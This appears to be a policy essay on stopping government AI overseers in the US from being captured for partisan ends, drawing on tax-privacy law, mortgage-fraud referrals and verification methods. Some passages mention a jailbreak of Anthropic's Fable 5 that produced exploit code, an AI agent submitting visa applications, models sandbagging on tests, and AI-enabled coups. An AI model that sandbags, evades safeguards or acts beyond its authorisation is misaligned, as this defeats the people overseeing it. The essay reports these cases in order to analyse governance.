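# How to Keep Government AI Overseers from Being Used Against Political Opponents

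## What an AI overseer can see and do, and how it could be used against opponents

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. Their newest models can find and exploit flaws in software, and governments also worry that the models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Several governments therefore test the models themselves, sometimes weeks before the public can use them. An overseer is a public or publicly supervised body that tests, inspects or restricts frontier labs.

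To check an AI lab, an overseer needs access to the model, and often incident reports and help from the lab's engineers. The same access is useful to a president or minister who wants to damage a rival. Political capture occurs when the governing party or leader controls an overseer for partisan ends. Its victims could be opposition politicians, journalists or campaigners who use the models, or a lab whose owners support a rival party. The task is to let governments check the labs without letting whoever holds office use the overseer against opponents.

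### Who oversees frontier labs in late 2026

American oversight rests largely on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days to build a classified benchmark that tests a model's skill at cyberattacks and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a lab can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners.

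The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the White House and other agencies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, so the secretary of war and the president can both direct it. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that it is unusual for an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, to judge commercial products this way. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It also found no public criteria for trusted partners.

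The order expressly rules out any licence or compulsory clearance, so a lab may decline to take part, though it is doubtful how free that choice is. Ropes & Gray expected the voluntary terms to harden as more companies joined, and those that stayed out to face informal pressure. Three weeks after the signing, the White House was already urging Meta to submit its models, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The length of the window was also negotiated. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

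Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot compare what officials do with what the framework allows.

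The main civilian tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and the secretary of commerce can direct it. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and a lead role in unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also lists joint work with the intelligence agencies.

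In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group is closer to the president than any other American overseer, reporting to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

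The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton will help run a working group on an accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

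Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The secretary of state can direct it, and labs give it access voluntarily. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and works under the commissioner responsible for technology. EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, which gives the office some distance from any one ruling party. The office also has much stronger powers than the British institute, because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to withdraw it and impose fines.

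### Two kinds of capture, and two kinds of independence

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the White House would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the centre's findings would be altered or muted to please the technology industry.

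Political capture of an AI overseer is a different danger from industry capture, in which the companies under supervision come to control the overseer. Both can happen at once, as when a president protects firms that support the governing party, but the remedies often conflict. Giving testers more independence from ministers may leave them relying on the labs for money and expertise. That is one worry about proposals modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

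Other people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre is weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. A powerful patron may give CAISI more influence, but its weakness also leaves it badly placed to refuse that patron's demands.

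The same report called CAISI "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. In May, however, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the centre as working under the direction of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said that it had renegotiated agreements with labs to reflect his directives. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish formal independence, which is legal protection from political control, from actual independence, which is how far an overseer decides without political direction in practice. A secretary may have the legal power to direct a laboratory but never interfere with its results. Strong legal protection also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will refuse requests from the president's staff, and US agency heads have largely lost their protection from removal anyway. An informal request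 to report to the White House could greatly reduce an overseer's actual independence without changing its legal status.

An overseer that publishes its findings gives outsiders some evidence that it is independent. Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed. The centre still publishes guidance, and NIST lists a new document on handling incidents during training and a draft on evaluation methods that is open for comment until February 2027. But general guidance is much safer for an agency under political pressure to publish than a bad result for a named company, so these documents do little to answer Congress's question.

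### What access may include

No overseer has all of the following, and in the United States much depends on private agreements. Between them, testing, incident reporting and investigation could open up:

- Unreleased models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had never used. Labs frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can plan an attack learns little from a refusal.
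- Internal systems. A lab's own staff may use a model for months before release, or use one that the company never sells. An inspector may also want to see the code, the training records, and the controls that stop someone stealing the model.
- Security findings. The June order set up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with companies to find and repair software flaws. Until a repair reaches everyone, a list of such flaws is also a list of ways in.
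- User records, meaning what people typed, what files they uploaded and which accounts they used. The order does not ask for these. A useful report of a jailbreak, however, will usually describe what some user did, and may identify the person.
- Staff communications. After a serious incident an investigator will want the emails and chat messages that show who knew of a problem and when. The same messages may show what employees think of the president.

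Access matters more when the overseer also has power over the companies. The NSA director can designate a model as covered, and officials have a say in which companies receive it early. The Super Intelligence Force has announced no legal powers of its own, but its members have many through their other posts. Ferguson's FTC can compel companies to produce documents. The Pentagon is a major customer, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. The government can also refer a case to prosecutors or impose export controls, as it has done with Anthropic. A lab has to consider all these powers when deciding how to answer even a polite request from Clayton's group.

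### Five routes to abuse

Delay is the simplest way to use the overseer against an opponent. Suppose the founder of a lab has paid for opposition advertising, and the lab's new model scores close to the secret threshold. The NSA director could rule that this model is covered but a rival's model with a similar score is not. The first lab would have to wait 30 days, and longer if officials objected to each trusted partner it proposed. The published order sets no deadline for the director's ruling or for the choice of partners. Because the scheme is voluntary, the lab could leave, at some risk to its government contracts, but it could not easily show unequal treatment, because the tests are classified. A 90-day window would have made delay more harmful, since a competitor can release a better model in that time.

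An overseer could also obtain records about opponents, sometimes without meaning to. For example, an official investigating foreign hackers might reasonably ask a lab for every account that used its model to analyse voter lists in October. The reply could include the opposition's campaign staff and reveal which districts worried them most. Once this material is in a government file, its safety depends on the rules about who may read the file and for what purpose.

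Officials may also press a lab over what its models say. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey had no special access to the labs. An overseer that already holds a lab's unreleased model would have more ways to pressure the lab over the same complaint.

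On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers large language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract over a breach the vendor failed to correct. Agencies may make exceptions for national security systems.

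Supporters can fairly say that the government is a customer setting terms for a product. Civil servants of any party should want a model that does not slant its answers, and the order disclaims any intent to regulate what companies sell to everyone else. The complaint behind it also had some basis. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones, and the company admitted the fault. Critics answer that the order defines neutrality by naming one side's ideas. Its main example of dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it gives no example from the right. Labs also tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition in a federal contract can change what the public reads.

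Taken alone, the order looks closer to the supporters' description, mainly because a vendor can comply through disclosure without changing a model's opinions. It is harder to separate from political pressure when the government is both customer and overseer. A lab whose next model is with the NSA may not want to find out whether an official complaining about an answer is acting as a customer or an overseer. Much the same is true of the June 2026 memorandum. It bars national security agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, according to MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies*. The ban could protect the president's opponents, as long as someone other than the president's appointees decides what counts as bias.

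Early access to a model's capabilities is itself an advantage. For example, a small team at an intelligence agency might have a test copy of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and the lab might have removed the safeguards at the agency's request. One member of the team could then point it at the email system that an opposition campaign uses, weeks before the campaign's own security staff have a comparable model. The June order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, confidentiality and insider risk, which could forbid this, but the public can't judge whether those requirements are any good while the framework stays secret.

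Finally, officials could leak what they learn or refer it for prosecution. Stan reported that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That is a proper matter for an overseer, but any lab that runs AI agents (models that act on other computer systems by themselves) may have similar embarrassing incidents. An official can do real harm by leaking one lab's incident and withholding another's, even if the leak is accurate.

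Prosecution could be misused in a similar way. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers, and Ropes & Gray warned that companies could face liability when their agents exceed their authorized access. In a hypothetical case, an overseer sends prosecutors its file on a lab a week before an election, just after the lab's chief executive has endorsed the challenger. The lab's agent did enter a system without permission, but two other labs had the same problem in the spring and nobody referred them. The court would have a genuine case before it, and the lab would have to prove that officials had singled it out.

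### Exclusive access to powerful AI

The most serious long-run misuse of these capabilities is a seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to do this, even in an established democracy. The report starts from the premise that rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to carry out orders. AI that replaces those people could remove this restraint if it obeyed a single leader, or if someone had secretly built it to do so. The report adds a third danger, that a few people might have exclusive access to the best systems, which does not require AI to be running the army or the ministries.

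The argument for this third danger starts with the claim that rival groups could still hold one another in check if everyone had AI that surpassed human experts at hacking, persuasion and strategy. But access will probably narrow, because rising costs leave fewer companies able to compete and governments may merge projects for security. Each project will also keep the most dangerous abilities from the public, and even from most employees, for fear of misuse. Those restrictions may not bind leaders, since company chiefs can demand full access on grounds of productivity and heads of state on grounds of national security. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability. A leader with that advantage would not need military force to seize power. The researchers expect exclusive access to also help with slower attacks on democracy, through better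 propaganda, better political strategy and a thorough search for weak points in the constitution.

The researchers acknowledged that their argument depends on systems far stronger than those of April 2025. Current American arrangements also do not yet give officials exclusive access. The lab still has its model, its staff keep using it, and trusted partners get access within about a month if the framework works as written. Officials would come closer to having exclusive access if partners had to wait longer, or if some models were never released beyond the government and a short list of companies it had helped choose.

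Forethought's researchers worry at least as much about company executives as about presidents, so they recommend more government oversight of frontier labs, with technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They also recommend a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and would share the strongest capabilities among several independent parties. They concede that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they count government oversight among those that no one can remove unilaterally. The American arrangements of 2026 fit that description poorly, because Trump created both the access framework and the Super Intelligence Force without a vote in Congress and can rewrite or abolish either in the same way.

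## Limits on what an overseer may collect, keep and pass on

Most protections against political capture depend on someone in office refusing an improper order. Limiting what the overseer collects works earlier, because nobody can leak or misuse a record that the overseer never received. Storing less also leaves less for foreign spies to steal. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) warns that a body with early access to every frontier lab would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets.

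### How the limits work

Data minimisation means collecting only what the task requires. An overseer that wants to know how much computing power a lab uses can ask the lab's cloud provider for billing records, which show how many chips ran and for how long, but not what they computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. It also describes a scheme in which providers count a customer's chip-hours and give a warning near a set threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. The main gap is that one provider's bills don't cover the lab's own data centres or anything it runs elsewhere.

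When an overseer does need information, purpose limitation forbids officials to use it for anything but the purpose they collected it for. They could send a lab's report of a jailbreak to the engineers repairing the fault, but not to someone investigating campaign donations. How much this rules out depends on how the purpose is worded. "National security" would permit almost any use, while "testing whether the model helps users make nerve agents" would permit very few.

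Separate teams make that rule easier to enforce. The people who test models would work apart from those who decide which models to restrict and those who refer cases to prosecutors. An official who wanted the file on a rival's donor would then have to ask another team for it, and the request would leave a trace.

An access log records who opened which file, when, and for which case. Software can make tampering detectable by storing a short fingerprint, called a hash, with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing entry 400 then changes every fingerprint from 400 onwards. If the overseer deposits the latest fingerprint with a court every night, an administrator can't later alter that day's entries without creating a mismatch with the court's copy. The log won't prevent an improper search or show that someone photographed a screen. Someone independent, usually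 an inspector general, also has to read it.

Deletion dates limit what the next government inherits. Deletion can also destroy evidence of abuse, so it makes sense to delete user data and raw transcripts early but keep the access log for years. Penalties for disclosure give each employee a personal reason to refuse an improper request, but the prosecutors who would enforce them work for the same president as the official who made the request.

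### Nixon and the tax service

American tax law contains most of these limits, largely because of President Richard Nixon. Until 1976 a president could give other agencies access to tax returns by executive order, and no statute specifically banned White House staff from asking the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an audit.

In September 1972, two months before the presidential election, Nixon's counsel John Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 staff and donors of George McGovern, the Democratic candidate. Dean wanted the IRS to investigate them. Walters warned that this would be disastrous and took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who agreed that the IRS should do nothing. Walters sealed the list and locked it in a safe. In 1973 he gave it to Congress's joint tax committee, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had acted on it.

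Other White House requests were more successful. Aides pressed the IRS about the finances of Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman, and IRS officials interviewed him during the campaign. A special IRS unit had also compiled files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many of them political activists. Walters's refusal protected the people on Dean's list, but Nixon could have looked for a more obedient commissioner. He had already replaced one, Randolph Thrower, who resisted White House pressure.

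In 1976 Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code. Returns, and nearly everything else the IRS learns about a taxpayer, are now confidential unless an exception applies. The main exceptions are:

- Tax officials may see a return when their own tax work requires it.
- Congress's tax committees may request returns.
- The president may request a return, but must personally sign a request that names the taxpayer and gives a specific reason. The joint tax committee receives regular reports of such requests.
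- Investigators of non-tax crimes generally need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer filed. Under section 6103(i)(2) they can get some other information, including an address, through a written request without a judge.

Agencies that receive tax information must generally keep records of their requests, restrict access, and return or destroy the material after use. Wilful unauthorized disclosure is a felony, and the taxpayer can sue.

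In 1998 Congress barred certain officials from asking the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer (*26 U.S.C. § 7217*). Connecticut Public (2025) described the ban as an attempt to prevent a repeat of Nixon's enemies list. It covers the president, the vice president, their staffs and cabinet-level officials, but not the attorney general, as PolicyRisk notes. Violators can face five years in prison. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Officials may still forward a taxpayer's own written request or ask for information under section 6103, and the treasury secretary may make a written request that follows from a change in tax policy.

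### The tax rules in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people suspected of immigration crimes. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that section 6103(i)(2) requires the investigating agency to supply the taxpayer's address, which helps show that it already has a particular person in mind. But for about 90 percent of the disclosures, the IRS matched only names and tax numbers, without comparing addresses. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could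 be a zip code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". One ICE employee received all the results, although the statute limits disclosure to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

The government defended the IRS's sharing of taxpayer data with ICE by arguing that an officer could be directly engaged in an investigation that began with a broad look at agency data. *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE* (Sikes, 2026) reports that the government also told an appeals court that blocking the sharing was hindering criminal law enforcement. A federal judge in Washington halted the sharing in November 2025, and the appeals court there upheld the order in September 2026. *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that this court called the law-enforcement complaint "a gripe with Congress" and warned IRS staff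 about civil and criminal penalties.

A judge in Massachusetts went further and barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. Thomson Reuters reported that the judge found ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating criminal investigations from civil enforcement. At the October 2026 hearing on the government's appeal, judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

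The government did win one case in February 2026, when the Washington appeals court declined to block the written agreement because the statute lets the IRS release an address in response to a proper request. The same court then stopped the procedure used in practice, which ignored requirements that the agreement had kept. Precise wording gave the judges requirements they could enforce, but the IRS had sent out more than 47,000 addresses before any court intervened.

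The ban on requesting audits has been harder to enforce. In spring 2025 Trump wrote that Harvard should perhaps lose its tax-exempt status. The blog Federal Tax Procedure asked whether such a public complaint could be an indirect request, and compared it with Henry II's outburst about Thomas Becket, which some of the king's followers took as an order to kill him. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *IRS … Meet Internal Revenue Code Section 6103*, if the IRS was already examining Harvard, someone may have leaked that to Trump in breach of section 6103, and if it was not, the threat itself probably broke section 7217.

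At a House hearing in March 2026, the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, answered "No" when asked whether anyone in the administration had suggested scrutinising tax-exempt groups for their political views, according to Capitol Releases. In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were drafting a plan to revoke the exemptions of left-leaning groups, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and hoped to finish much of it before the midterm elections. Two Democratic senators demanded the plan and any related requests to the IRS in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Outsiders have little means of checking, because secrecy meant to protect taxpayers can also hide an attempt to target them. When the watchdog group American Oversight asked for records of people and groups the White House had named for possible audit, the IRS replied that all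 such records were exempt from disclosure.

Trump's own tax affairs have tested the other half of the ban, which covers stopping audits. In January 2026 Trump sued the IRS for $10 billion over a contractor's leak of his tax information. The settlement in May included an addendum that barred the IRS from pursuing pending audits of Trump, his family and his businesses. In a letter, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden argued that this appeared to break section 7217 and questioned whether Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had the authority to sign the addendum (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Section 7217 does not cover the attorney general, so investigators would probably have to show that the president or another covered official had asked for the audits to end.

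Neither law does much about bias that starts inside the IRS rather than with a president's request for an audit. In 2013, for example, the IRS admitted that its staff had used terms such as "Tea Party" to single out conservative groups' applications for tax exemption.

### The mortgage-fraud referrals

Mortgage files have no protection as detailed as section 6103. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American home loans and hold records on millions of borrowers. The agency's director, Bill Pulte, also chairs both companies. In 2025 he asked the Justice Department to investigate four prominent Democrats for mortgage fraud. Inman's *DoJ Whiffs in Third Attempt to Indict Trump Nemesis* (2025) lists them as New York Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff, Representative Eric Swalwell and Federal Reserve governor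 Lisa Cook. All four denied wrongdoing.

The case against Cook relied on two mortgage agreements, which described homes in Michigan and Georgia as her principal residence. Lenders often give better terms on a principal residence. In *Response by Governor Lisa D. Cook* (Lowell, 2026), Cook's lawyer wrote that she had signed the Georgia form by mistake after telling the lender it was a second home. The lawyer added that the lender never sold that loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so the FHFA's guidelines did not apply to it, and cited reports that Trump had signed similar papers for two Florida homes in 1993.

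Pulte's stated reason was that mortgage fraud endangers the companies the FHFA supervises. That concern is legitimate for a housing regulator, but it does not explain why these borrowers came under scrutiny. When asked how he had come to accuse Cook, he refused to explain "our sources and methods", according to a September 2025 post reproduced by LampLighter (2026) in *Trump to Probe Allegations of Mortgage Fraud by Fed Gov Cook*.

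Fannie Mae's ethics investigators received complaints that senior officials had improperly told employees to pull the mortgage documents of James and others. *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Kurtz, 2026) describes what happened next, drawing on Wall Street Journal reports. The investigators took the matter to the FHFA's acting inspector general, Joe Allen. He passed a report to the prosecutors handling James's case, partly because it might help her defence. The administration then removed Allen and fired about a dozen of Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations staff. Pulte denies improperly pulling any files, and an FHFA spokesperson accused the Journal's anonymous sources of "completely fabricating" claims (Walter-Warner, 2025).

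A grand jury in Maryland examined how officials had handled the Schiff investigation, according to National Mortgage News' *DOJ examining handling of Schiff mortgage investigation*. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, agreed to examine whether Pulte had misused his position and planned to start in April 2026, according to National Mortgage News' *GAO to investigate FHFA's Pulte over mortgage fraud claims*.

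The Schiff investigation stalled, and by December 2025 only James had faced charges. A judge dismissed her indictment because the government had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor, and a grand jury then declined to re-indict her, according to Michigan Public's *Grand jury rejects new mortgage fraud indictment against New York Attorney General* (2025). Another grand jury refused a week later, Bloomberg's *DOJ Again Fails to Indict James for Alleged Mortgage Fraud* (2025) reported. The Justice Department appealed the dismissal, and in 2026 Pulte made two new referrals over James's insurance papers, citing material that an activist lawyer had posted, The Blaze reported.

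Trump used the Cook referral as grounds to fire her, but the Supreme Court temporarily blocked the firing in June 2026. Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* reported no sign at the time that a criminal case was moving forward. Rugaber's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that Trump nevertheless set up a "committee of inquiry" into the same allegations in October. Cook's lawyer said in November that Cook would not take part in the committee's hearing unless the White House changed the arrangements.

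A confidentiality law might not have prevented all this, because American counties usually keep mortgage agreements as public records. A ban on searching for named people without prior evidence would have helped more. AI overseers need both rules, and the ban on such searches should bind the attorney general and the overseer's own director as well as the White House. The danger is close to AI policy. Trump made Pulte acting director of national intelligence in June 2026, and Jay Clayton, who now holds that post, leads the Super Intelligence Force.

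### Inspecting a model without taking it away

An overseer can often test a model while it stays on the lab's servers. Officials send it questions and record the answers, so they never hold the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can't take a copy. But the lab can see the questions, which is a problem if the test is classified, and officials have to trust that the answers came from the right model.

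Secure hardware can help with both problems. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, that the computer's owner can't normally read. The lab loads its encrypted model and the overseer loads its encrypted test. The chip then produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, and both sides check that it matches the version they agreed on before either releases its key. The test runs, and only the agreed result, perhaps a single score, leaves the enclave. The two sides still have to trust the chipmaker, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break into the enclave. Ansari argued that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, since nobody can make it impossible.

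A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics. The lab first publishes a fingerprint of its model, which commits it to that version without revealing the weights. When the model answers a test question, the lab also supplies a proof that the committed model produced the answer. The overseer can check the proof without learning anything else about the model. Producing such proofs for a large model takes far more computation than running it, so they are more practical for a sample of answers than for every answer. Proofs about how a lab trained a model are further from practical use, and Ansari placed them among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in the paper.

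Overseers can also limit who sees the results. Nguyen and colleagues proposed three tiers, with unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities for people with clearance. They wanted the tiers fixed from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. Publishing every lab's rating on the same schedule would make it harder to leak one company's bad result and hide another's.

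A report designed to protect trade secrets may still contain too much personal information. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a standard form on which labs would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches in the models they use internally. The form leaves out trade secrets but includes transcripts as evidence. If labs used the same form for public products, those transcripts could identify customers, so someone would have to remove personal details before the lab sent the form.

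### An example: checking a bioweapon filter

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a lab's chatbot blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The obvious method is to demand a month of conversations and read the suspicious ones, but that would also give officials the private questions of politicians and journalists. The overseer could take these steps instead.

1. It writes 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless biology questions, and sends them through ordinary accounts so that the lab can't give them special treatment. If the chatbot blocks all 1,000 dangerous requests, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of similar requests would get through. The harmless questions show whether the filter is also blocking students and doctors.
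2. It checks, through signed fingerprints from the lab's servers, that the filter it tested is the one the public uses.
3. It supplies a program that looks for bioweapon requests in real conversations. The lab and an outside reviewer inspect the program to make sure it doesn't search for anything else. It runs in a secure enclave on the lab's premises and releases only totals, for example that it found 1,200 dangerous requests last month and the filter missed 50.
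4. A reviewer without access to account names studies the 50 failures at the lab and writes new requests that exploit the same weaknesses. The overseer receives these invented versions and uses them to test the repair.

Totals can still reveal information about particular people. An official could ask for one total covering all users and another covering everyone except a campaign's office, then subtract to get the office's total. The overseer should therefore set its questions in advance, bar any breakdown by employer or small area, and withhold very small numbers. The lab could also cheat by leaving conversations out of the sample. Comparing the number of conversations in the enclave with billing records would expose a large omission but probably not a small one.

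If the reviewer finds what looks like a real plot, the name should go straight to the police under a narrow emergency rule, not to the overseer, who does not need it to judge the filter. The disclosure should be recorded in the access log.

### Checks that need deeper access

Some dangers do not show up in a chatbot's answers. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, may require studying the model's internal workings. To learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, testers also need permission to retrain the model.

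Mehta's proposal would weight each hour of testing by the tester's access to the model. An hour with the full weights counts as 1, an hour with permission to retrain the model as 0.7, and an hour of asking questions from outside as 0.2. On that scale, 100 hours of outside testing by a fully independent team count as only 20. The numbers are placeholders that illustrate what an overseer gives up when it accepts less access. It can recover some of the loss by sending named testers to work on the lab's machines at the lab and letting only their written findings leave the building.

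Security inspectors have to examine the lab's defences directly, because they can't learn from an enclave's score whether an employee could copy the weights onto a drive. Investigators who need staff emails after an incident can limit the search to the people and dates involved.

A hacking investigation is the hardest case to fit within these limits, because officials need to know whose account was used. Their request could be modelled on Section 6103. Investigators would identify the intrusion and the suspected account, say which officers will see the reply, and get a judge's order before reading any conversations. A demand for every account that analysed voter lists in October would fail because it identifies neither a suspect nor a crime.

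## Fixed criteria, written reasons and review by the courts

Limiting the information an overseer can see does not stop it from making a biased decision. An official who has never seen a user record can still delay one lab's model and not its rival's. If no public rule sets which models must wait, the official can nearly always find a technical reason for the delay. The official may not even need to act, because a lab whose next release depends on one person's goodwill has good reason to keep its executives quiet during an election campaign.

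Fixed procedures make fair treatment less dependent on officials' goodwill. A dishonest official can still try to punish an opponent, but has to break a rule or write down a false reason, which someone else may notice.

### What the procedures require

If an overseer publishes its thresholds, labs know in advance which test results will lead to a restriction. The overseer can publish its method and the score that counts as dangerous while keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do. Labs may train a model to score just under the threshold, so the overseer has to change its questions often. It also needs some power to restrict a model that passes the test but later proves dangerous, and this is the power officials are most likely to abuse.

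Written findings state what the overseer found, which rule applies, and what the lab must do to have the restriction lifted. The overseer should finish them before the decision takes effect, because officials who write their reasons afterwards can fit them to what they have already done.

A deadline is only useful if the law also says what happens when the overseer misses it. Under American drug law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. If the default were refusal, an official could punish a company by not acting on its application. Default approval carries the opposite risk, that an official could help a friend's company by doing nothing. Approval is still the better default for most AI models, because an overseer that has found a serious danger can write it down within a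 month. But a model that has already crossed a published danger threshold should stay restricted until the overseer decides. The law should also set a default for deadlocked boards, since a deadlock leaves the application undecided too.

Equal treatment means running the same test on every comparable model and explaining any difference in the results. The lab must also be able to appeal to someone the original official doesn't supervise. In national security cases, that person needs access to classified evidence.

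Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 show what can happen when officials skip most of these steps.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order on testing frontier models. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

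At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

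The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Officials took a much more serious view, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

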